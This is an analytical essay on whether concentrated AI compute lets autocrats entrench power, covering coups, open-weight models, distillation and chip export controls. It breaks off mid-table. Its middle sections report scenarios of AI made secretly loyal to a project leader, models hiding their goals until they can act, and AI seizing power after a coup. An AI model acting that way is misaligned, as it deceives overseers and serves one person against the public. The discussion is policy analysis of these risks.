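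Drago and Laine take a much older example of weapons shaping who holds power from the 2024 study *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze weapons were highly effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Advanced chips are scarce today, as bronze was. If they became cheap and plentiful, then by the same reasoning, power would spread out.

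### Where compute comes in

Forethought identifies three things that could make coups more likely: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. All three depend on AI far more advanced than what existed in April 2025, when Forethought was writing. It has in mind systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

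AI could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a standoff with a rival power. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. After a coup, a leader with loyal AI could use it to replace even the people who had helped him. That would protect him from regime insiders, who are usually the greater danger to an autocrat.

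Compute limits how many people a ruler could replace with AI, because every AI worker is a copy of a model running on chips. Forethought assumes that a copy working at human speed needs between 10^13 and 10^17 calculations a second, the range of estimates for the human brain. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15. At that rate, the 20 million or so H100-equivalents that chip sellers had delivered by late 2025 could run between 200,000 and 2 billion copies, each working almost five times as many hours a year as a person. A ruler with 1% of those chips could run between 2,000 copies, barely enough to staff a ministry, and 20 million, enough to replace the entire civil service of most countries.

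The range is too wide to tell from these figures alone whether a ruler would need a large share of the world's compute. The ruler would also need robots to replace soldiers, and making them takes factories as well as chips. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

The danger of AI with secret loyalties comes mainly from the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to systems that the army buys. Researchers have already shown that a model can hide its goals until it has a chance to act on them.

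Such a scheme depends on compute because training new models takes many chips, and a project's leaders largely decide who can use them. Forethought therefore wants several people to sign off on any compute-intensive work. Concentration across the industry adds to the danger. If one developer is far ahead, the companies that build weapons may all have to use its AI, and nobody outside that developer would have the expertise to check it for hidden loyalties.

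Concentrated compute matters most for exclusive access to the most advanced models. The cost of developing these models was growing about 2.5 times a year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by two-thirds a year. If both trends continue for two years, the best model will cost about six times as much to develop, while a model as good as today's best will need only a ninth of the compute. Smaller groups can therefore often match the leaders a year or two later, but fewer and fewer can afford to lead.

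The faster AI improves, the more that delay matters. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone will bring about three years' worth of progress in the first four months. In that case, even a four-month lead would be very large. Governments might also merge the leading developers into a single project for security reasons. Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Even if the best model were published, whoever owns most of the chips would still have an advantage, because they could run many more copies or let each one work on a problem for longer.

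Drago and Laine are less sure that AI makes coups easier. Fewer people would have to cooperate in a coup, but software can also set stricter limits on who may give orders than custom or training can. A ruler who controls that software would be harder to overthrow, and so would a constitution that the software enforced.

### What the arguments take for granted

Both arguments assume that AI will replace a lot of human labour, but in different amounts; the revenue argument requires AI to do most of the work in the economy. Workers' share of American income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people used to move on to more complex tasks, which AI may also be able to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.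 If progress stalled halfway, governments would still need most of their taxpayers.

The argument about force could apply much earlier, because a ruler doesn't have to automate farms and offices to stay in power. He needs enough loyal machines to keep the rest of the army from intervening, and perhaps enough to run the police. Much of the argument depends on whether AI can replace soldiers and police.

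Another assumption is that the ruler receives the income, which matters because oil seems to have helped autocrats only once their governments collected the rents. Drago and Laine expect governments to get their share through corporate taxes, but they also expect the AI developers to collect rents from the whole economy and become as powerful as states. AI might then entrench the owners of these companies instead of the ruler, or make them his rivals. Outside the United States and China, most of the profits would go to foreign companies.

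The last assumption is that whoever controls the hardware controls the AI systems running on it. Forethought's own scenarios cast doubt on this. In one, the American government puts all its leading AI research and compute into a single project in 2030. Although the government has the chips and robots, the project's director controls the training and secretly makes every later system loyal to himself, including the army's drones and tanks. When the president threatens to escalate a conflict with another country, combat robots surround the White House and the director declares himself head of state.

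Hackers could do something similar to systems they hadn't built. So AI may replace the danger a ruler faces from disloyal generals with a danger from engineers and their bosses. Concentrated compute increases that danger because it leaves him fewer suppliers to play off against one another.

### Capable of any job, yet still obedient

The conclusion that a ruler will become secure follows from either argument only if AI can do almost any job, including a general's, and still obeys the ruler. That combination may be unlikely, because a system that can outwit every opponent of the regime could presumably outwit the ruler too, and keeping very capable AI under control is an unsolved problem.

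Forethought argues that the risk of a coup exists whether or not developers solve alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. If they solve it, they can align a system with one person's wishes as easily as with the public good. If they fail without noticing, a plotter may trust the system and use it, and the coup might succeed until the AI takes power for itself. Plotters would probably be deterred only if the AI was obviously disobedient.

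Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because competition between states and between companies gives each of them reasons to hand over more work to AI.

These replies support the claim that ordinary people could lose power better than they support the claim that rulers will keep it. In Forethought's case of unnoticed failure, the new ruler eventually loses power to his own machines. To stay in office for decades, he would need AI that remained obedient through many generations of models, after he had dismissed most of the people who could have warned him that something was wrong.

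Developers could also make AI obey something other than the ruler. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, buying military AI from several independent developers, and ensuring that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought believes these measures could make the risk of a coup very low if work on them starts early. But it designed them for democracies. In an established autocracy, the ruler can usually change the law, so AI that followed it faithfully might not constrain him.

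## The case that compute and AI capability spread too fast to hold a regime up

Most of the dangers Forethought describes are greater if one ruler or company has AI that nobody else can match. On the diffusion view, nobody can keep such an advantage for long. Hardware improves, developers learn to do more with it, some of them publish their models for anyone to download, and others train new models on the outputs of better ones. Even a government with no chips of its own can rent them, or pay to use a model running in somebody else's data centre.

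### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Training a program to recognise what is in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute falls like this to better hardware and more efficient algorithms. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and more efficient algorithms let developers train a model to the same standard with less computation.

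Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the gain at two to six times a year, which means that after one year the same result takes between a half and a sixth of the computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three to four times a year, though one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models, not training them. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by looking only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,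 in California.)

The data are limited because companies often keep their training compute secret and tests go out of date once models master them. But even by the lower estimates, a model that only the richest developers can afford to train this year will cost far less to train in three years.

Hardware has not become cheaper as steadily. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after inflation. The newer chip does far more work, but CNAS found that renting an older H100 also became more expensive in 2026. So most of the recent fall in costs has probably come from software.

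### The leaders gain too

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance. Both functions rise over time, so a given level of performance takes less money and more people can reach it, which they call the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance. This performance effect helps the biggest spenders as well as everyone else.

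Suppose a leading developer can afford 100 units of compute, a police ministry can afford 1, and a model that can plan a hacking campaign takes 100 units to train. Only the leader can train it today. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, the same model takes 1 unit after two years, and the ministry can train it too. But the leader also benefits from the efficiency gains, and it has bought more chips in the meantime. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. If the leader's compute triples each year, the leader has 900 units by the time the ministry can train the old model.

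The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement:

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the ministry can train the model | Leader's compute by then, as a multiple of the ministry's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | about 148,000 |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 10,000 |
| 10 times | 2 years | 900 |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | about 360 |

The first two rows exaggerate the leader's advantage, because a company already spending tens of billions of dollars a year is unlikely to triple its budget every year for four years, let alone nearly seven. Nor does 900 times the compute make a model 900 times as useful, because each further improvement usually takes more compute than the last.

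How much the extra performance is worth depends on the task. Some tasks have a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and latecomers catch up. In a contest, such as high-speed trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model may win nearly every time. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such contests even when their advantage is small.

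The example also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found reasons to doubt this. An earlier study had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they didn't test themselves added less than another tenfold, so small models had gained less than 100-fold in all.

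They attribute most of the difference to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because its advantage over the design it replaced grows with compute. In their experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5 times a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5 times a year. At the slower rate, the ministry would wait 11 years for its hacking model. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since even a hundredth of a leader's compute is far more than these experiments used. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate from small training runs to ones at least 100,000 times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to huge training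 runs because they were planning such runs, and that they might have found different ones if they had had less compute.

### Models anyone can download

A ministry doesn't need to train its own AI model if it can use an open-weight one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to use. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

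Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of ability. Epoch AI's collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

The lag is longer for some skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in the summer of 2026 and found open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That lag is at the low end of the six to twelve months that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario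 Amodei, estimated in May for China in the most dangerous hacking skills.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap between open models and the leading ones moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did. Open models took eight and a half months to match the first model trained to reason at length before answering. They took under five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the period when models began to work reliably as agents. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each cycle, but there have been only three cycles, and Epoch AI's figures do not show the gap narrowing in this way over the past year.

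These measurements may overstate the ability of open models. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though an open model, Kimi K3, scores higher on their tests. Companies also finish training their models months before anyone outside can use them. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. For Fable 5, Cloutier and colleagues allow for a delay of 114 days. Added to a four-month lag, that delay gives a company's staff a lead of nearly eight months over someone waiting for an open model.

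"Four months behind" also means only that open models now match the best closed models of four months ago. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that how long an open model will take to reach today's frontier is a separate question that requires a forecast.

The largest open models need a server full of chips, but smaller ones soon catch up with them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier, though the lag in everyday use may be longer because developers tend to tune small models for benchmark tests. Progress from here may be slower. At the AI Engineer conference (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on the same chip by late 2027, a forecast he called conservative. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model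 from February 2026 on a set of hacking tasks, so even if a model that capable runs on the gaming chip in late 2027, the chip would be more than a year and a half behind on those tasks.

Rented access spreads new capabilities faster than downloads do, but the owner can withdraw it. When OpenAI blocked users in China in July 2024, programmers there turned to open models, mostly Meta's, as Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. Developers can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, but they can stop publishing new ones. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through the companies' own services. If other developers did the same, open models would gradually fall behind.

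### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI had paid to build the model that produced the answers, and the researchers could reuse them as often as they liked. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early and much smaller example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it was distilled from, with about 3% of the computation used to train that model.

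In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from the models, often through resellers that hid where the requests came from. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and makes development much faster and cheaper.

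The agencies don't estimate how far behind the Chinese models would be without distillation, and some of their details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Such errors don't refute the main charge, but they make the document a poor source on how much distillation contributed.

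People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. In a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

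If the American official is right, the spread of AI depends partly on the companies being copied, which could detect and block the requests or slightly corrupt their answers to suspicious customers, as the agencies recommend. If the Chinese developers' account is right, blocking distillation would only slow them down. Either way, the Chinese developers have kept up with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together, yet its lead over Z.ai's best model seems to be a matter of months.

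### Wide access as a remedy

In his letter *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, shares Drago and Laine's fear that rulers will neglect people whose work they no longer need, as some oil-rich rulers do. But he sees the danger as depending partly on only a few people having access to AI, and access could be spread widely.

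The investor Marc Andreessen argued that companies would spread AI without any help, just as Tesla wants to sell its cars to as many people as possible. Ng replies that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy them. He therefore proposes making AI tools cheaper and teaching as many people as possible to use them. He hopes this would let people keep producing something of value and have a say in how their societies use AI, though he isn't sure it would be enough.

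The research on oil gives his proposal some support. Oil exports were associated with less democracy, but food exports, which bring income to many private growers, were not. If competition keeps AI models cheap and millions of people earn a living with them, a government has to collect its revenue from those people, much as it does now.

But Ng's remedy works only while a person with AI produces more than AI alone. In the earlier example of the ruler and the schools, schooling stopped paying for itself because AI could do the pupils' future work. Giving the pupils the same AI wouldn't change that, and making it cheaper would encourage employers to replace them sooner. Ng fears a world in which AI makes workers unnecessary, but his remedy is better suited to one in which it makes them more productive. The political half of the remedy is for citizens to understand the technology. That doesn't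 depend on their wages, but a ruler might stop them from using what they know.

### What spread does for rulers and their opponents

Even if AI spreads as fast as the diffusion view predicts, rulers may not be any weaker, because the police can download a model as easily as a dissident can. Much of what rulers want from AI also already works nearly as well as it can. Pilz and colleagues mention face recognition, which makes very few errors, and filters for unwanted text, where even a weak language model may catch most of the targeted material. Rulers don't need exclusive access to AI for these tasks, and a poor dictatorship can have nearly the same software as a rich one if it has the hardware to run it.

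Hacking is a better example of how the spread of AI capability could weaken rulers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. A group of exiles could afford that, and a regime that had automated its police work would give them many targets. But the secret police can buy many more attacks and use them against the exiles' computers.

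The historical parallel with iron weapons is weaker than it looks. Iron spread power because each spear needed someone to carry it, so whoever could arm the most people had the advantage. An AI model doesn't need a person behind each copy, so the advantage goes to whoever has more chips, usually the ruler. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so running many copies could remain expensive even if the models are free.

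Even a short lead in AI could also be enough for a coup, which can succeed in a day. If the plotters needed better AI than anyone else, they would need it only until they won. By the time their opponents had an equally good model, the plotters would control the army and the data centres, and could confiscate other people's chips. For now, this danger is mainly in the United States, where developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Most existing autocrats are still waiting for the technology to spread to them.

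Open models give a regime an advantage that rented ones lack. AISI notes that users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, and that the developer can't change it or shut it down. The safeguards are also easy to remove. AISI counts privacy and control as benefits for ordinary users, but a security ministry would value them just as much, since no foreign company could see what it was doing or refuse to help. The ministry would still need to obtain physical chips to run the model.

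## The case that dependence on foreign chips restrains autocracies

The supplier-leverage view holds that concentrated compute is a weakness for most autocracies, because they have to buy chips from foreign suppliers who can refuse to sell. The United States and its allies control the best chips and the machines that make them. Supporters of this view disagree about how to use that advantage. Some would deny chips to autocracies, above all China, so that their rulers fall behind. Others would sell them American chips, cloud services and AI models, so that they come to depend on the seller.

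Denying an autocratic ruler chips limits what he can do with AI. Selling him chips expands what he can do, but it also lets the seller threaten to cut him off, and that threat is useful only while the sales continue.

### Withholding the chips

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for denying chips to autocracies. Like Forethought and Kulveit et al., he expects powerful AI to free autocrats from relying on people who might refuse their orders. It could also read a whole country's communications, identify people who disagree with the government even if they have never said so, and direct drones against them. The population would have no comparable AI to defend itself with.

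Building such AI takes a lot of compute. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China has plenty of electricity and talent and lags meaningfully only in chips. Its chipmakers can't legally buy EUV machines. He therefore considers chips, and the tools for making them, the most important factor the United States can control. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on two possible futures for competition with China, adds that clever engineering can't make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, so a lead in chips turns into a lead in algorithms.

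Restricting chip exports would delay autocracies. Anthropic thinks tighter controls, combined with action against distillation, could put American developers 12 to 24 months ahead. Amodei doubts that controls can hold autocracies back for more than a few years, because they will eventually make their own chips. He wants democracies to use those years to build powerful AI more carefully, while staying far enough ahead to contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

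That last step is the weakest. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so automated repression could arrive there a year or two late. To prevent it altogether, democracies would have to use their lead. Amodei suggests that their intelligence services could weaken autocracies from within, and Anthropic expects the United States to gain bargaining power over China, but neither explains how this would protect Chinese citizens. Amodei also warns that if rival powers had equally strong AI, each could still repress its own people.

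In *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critic of Amodei objects that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. This argues against treating China as a military danger, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry about repression inside China. It does raise the question of how American military strength would help the people living there.

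Denying a regime chips may also do more to stop it from leading in AI than from using AI at home. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output of computing power will fall from about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. But if Nvidia's output grows as fast as the industry's has, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, Huawei's would still grow by about a quarter. China could therefore fall further behind in developing the best models and still have more compute for its police every year.

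### Amodei's ranking of who might misuse AI

Amodei worries most about those who have the best access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression. He ranks four groups by how serious a danger they pose:

1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. **Democracies with advanced AI.** AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence agencies from turning on its own people.
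3. **Non-democracies with large data centres.** Most have no company that can develop leading models, but their governments could in principle seize the data centres and use the AI running there.
4. **AI companies.** They control data centres and models and can influence millions of users, though they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei admits that this is awkward for him to say as the head of one.

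Denying chips to autocracies addresses the first danger and part of the third. It does nothing about democracies and companies that already have the chips. For democracies, Amodei proposes firm limits, including a ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. He also wants much closer scrutiny of AI companies.

He is less definite about data centres in non-democracies. He thinks they could in principle help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them, and he sees little risk unless they are very large. On balance, he advises caution about building very large ones where the rule of law is weak.

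### Selling the whole package

In July 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries by exporting American AI. According to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the export packages include hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as healthcare and education. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* explains that the Commerce Department is to collect proposals from groups of companies, and other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, help arrange the deals.

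Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave Congress his reasons for selling in a statement of 1 December 2026, published as *'I take full responsibility'*. He argued that countries that build on American infrastructure become markets for American models and companies, and that Washington will have more say over who gets the most advanced technology if American technology becomes the global standard.

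Huang thinks refusing to sell has the opposite effect. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports his warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its products and set its own standards before expanding abroad. He compared this to the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which he thinks the United States made a mistake it shouldn't repeat. But he accepts that national security must limit exports. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

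Chip sales would restrain a ruler only if Washington also used its influence on behalf of his citizens. A customer's dependence on American chips doesn't by itself spread democratic values, which Huang counts among the reasons for America to win the AI race. The United States could instead use that dependence to win contracts or military bases.

A supply cutoff also takes effect much faster for some parts of the package than for others. A company can immediately cut off access to a model running in its own data centre, but chips it has already delivered keep working. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note in their Carnegie study that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. Suppose a ruler has bought 20,000 chips a year for five years, and each lasts five years. If the supplier then stops selling, he still has 60,000 of his 100,000 chips two years later. He will have fallen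 far behind the leading AI developers, but the cutoff may hardly affect his police's work.

Chhabra thinks chipmaking tools give more lasting leverage than finished chips. Buyers can stockpile or smuggle chips, but a country that wants to make its own needs a full set of tools, which are exceptionally hard to copy.

### A customer that doesn't want to depend

Louis-Vincent Gave, head of the financial services firm Gavekal, likened Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's: get China hooked, then have power over it. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets his remark beside Amodei's reply that China can't be made "addicted" to American chips. Amodei thinks China will build its own chip industry regardless, and that selling it chips gives it a big boost in the meantime. Chhabra adds that Beijing's "dual circulation" strategy aims to free China from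 foreign inputs while making other countries depend on Chinese products.

A government that sees the danger of depending on foreign chips can refuse them, at least if it has some of its own. China's behaviour in 2026 supports this point. The Trump administration had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best, yet Nvidia reported in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products.

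Beijing's restrictions are also consistent with Huang's claim that Chinese chipmakers benefit when Nvidia is absent from their market. But if Beijing is willing to keep Nvidia out itself, American export controls are only part of the reason Huawei is protected from competition, and lifting them might not end that protection.

The two camps are closer on sales to other countries. Chhabra and Anthropic both want to export American AI, as long as doing so doesn't strengthen Chinese companies. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba build many cheap data centres in poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there. China can spare the chips in this scenario because it meets its own needs partly with American ones. If that is right, selling American chips to China would help Huawei expand abroad, which Huang hopes to prevent.

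### Keeping compute in democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to influence where companies build data centres as well as who can buy chips. Like supporters of the entrenchment view, they fear that AI could make autocrats less dependent on skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and less dependent on armies, which may become rival centres of power. AI could also make surveillance cheaper. Many authoritarian regimes, including China's, already spend as much on domestic security as on external defence.

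They also fear accidents, because autocracies tend to suppress dissent and hide bad news, as the Soviet Union did before the Chernobyl disaster. Doing the same while building powerful AI could cause a catastrophe. A clear lead would put democracies under less pressure to cut corners on safety. Like Amodei, Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't think democracies can keep powerful AI from autocracies indefinitely.

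A government with data centres on its territory can tax them, inspect them and set rules for their use, even if foreigners own them. The plan is therefore for a loose coalition of democracies to build most of the world's compute. Members would approve each other's investments faster, jointly secure scarce materials, and perhaps get preferential access to chips. The Biden administration tried something similar with its AI diffusion rule, which gave countries different levels of access to chips depending partly on their security ties with the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest negotiating a new version with allies instead of imposing it on them.

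Hosting compute can also give a country leverage over its suppliers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the power of OPEC's members. A country or bloc with even a few percent of the world's compute could do real damage by credibly threatening to take it offline. An autocracy could make that threat too, so large American data centres in the Gulf expose American companies to risk as well as giving them influence.

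Amodei proposes a stricter coalition in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Governments less committed to democracy could join later if they met the same standards.

This fills a gap in the argument for selling by making a ruler's access to chips depend on how he treats his people. But accepting the condition would be much riskier for some rulers than for others. A ruler who felt secure might give up mass surveillance in return for better chips. One who relied on surveillance to stay in office would have good reason to buy from Huawei or make do with less compute instead. The coalition would therefore probably have less influence over the most repressive regimes than over others.

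### The money on each side

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it gains if export controls hold them back. While chips are scarce, American companies, including Anthropic, may also get those that China can't buy. However, Anthropic gave up some revenue for its position in September 2025, when it barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models, though this also made it harder for competitors to copy them.

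Nvidia sells the chips, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for years to increase Nvidia's profits. Huang said that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply fully.

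These interests are a reason to check the numbers, though they don't show that either side is wrong. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that production was probably about 100 times as large. Together, these figures suggest a gap of up to 400 times. Five months later, Anthropic used an estimate that puts Nvidia 25 times ahead of Huawei. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who sell neither chips nor models, expect China to produce 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, a gap of 50 to 100 times. China is far behind on all of these estimates, though probably by less than Chhabra's figures imply.

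### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Anthropic replies to Huang that Beijing started its main programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the American controls. That shows China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls could still have strengthened the effort. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei, and their money helps Huawei improve.

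Controls on chipmaking tools work in the other direction by limiting how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. For the next few years, the production estimates suggest limited supply will matter more than the extra demand. In the longer run Huang may be right, and even Amodei expects China to make its own chips eventually. The case for denial is therefore much stronger if AI that can replace soldiers and officials arrives within a few years than if it takes 15, although Amodei would refuse to sell in either case.

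### Friendly autocrats

American chip sales can also strengthen autocrats who are on good terms with Washington. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the United States should work with the Gulf states but warn against relying on them too heavily, partly because these governments want to use AI for surveillance and social control.

Supporters of exports can reply that if the United States refuses to sell, China may sell instead, on worse terms. An American company that runs the data centre can at least see who its customers are and withdraw its models. How much this protects citizens depends on the contract. The White House requires its export packages to comply with export controls, but a government can obey a rule against passing chips to China and still use them to track its own dissidents.

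### If Washington is the danger

How far American leverage over chips serves democracy depends on how democratic the US government is. A president could use control over chips to reward foreign rulers for personal favours, or to put pressure on other democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allied governments' doubts about American reliability understandable, but argue that those governments can't do without American technology and capital.

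Those allies have some leverage too. The United States can't keep chipmaking tools from China without the Netherlands and Japan, and Chhabra complains that allied controls are still weaker than American ones. This dependence makes it harder for Washington to run a chip embargo alone, but it also means a coalition might restrain how an American president uses chips abroad.

The problem is harder in the United States. Amodei notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and he thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk to analyse it, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. These measures all depend on American courts and lawmakers. The country has about three-quarters of the world's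 compute, so foreign suppliers could do little to restrain an authoritarian American government quickly. Taiwan could in theory stop making chips for the United States, but it would risk losing its main source of military support.

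## The case that loyalty and information, not hardware, decide whether a regime lasts

Supporters of the regime-politics view think rulers fall because they misjudge what people want or because the people they rely on desert them, and more chips may not solve either problem. They accept that AI helps with surveillance and censorship, but they doubt that enough compute would make a ruler much more secure. Most people who argue about selling chips to autocracies believe it would.

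### How suspicious is suspicious enough?

A system that predicts who will oppose the government gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies action. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the threshold is low, the police catch more opponents but also go after many harmless people, who may turn against the regime. Raising it means the police go after fewer people but miss more opponents.

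When dissidents are rare, a surveillance system can flag far more innocent people than dissidents. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 dissidents, and the system flags 95% of them but also 2% of everyone else. The police then get a list of 950 dissidents and 19,980 innocent people, or about 21 innocent people for each dissident. Fewer than 5% of the people on the list are dissidents.

If p is the share of dissidents in the population, s the share of dissidents the system catches, and f the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

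Innocent people flagged per dissident caught = f(1 − p) / (s × p)

Moving the threshold changes s and f together. With invented figures for the same city, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Dissidents caught | Dissidents missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per dissident caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 10%) | 990 | 10 | 99,900 | 101 |
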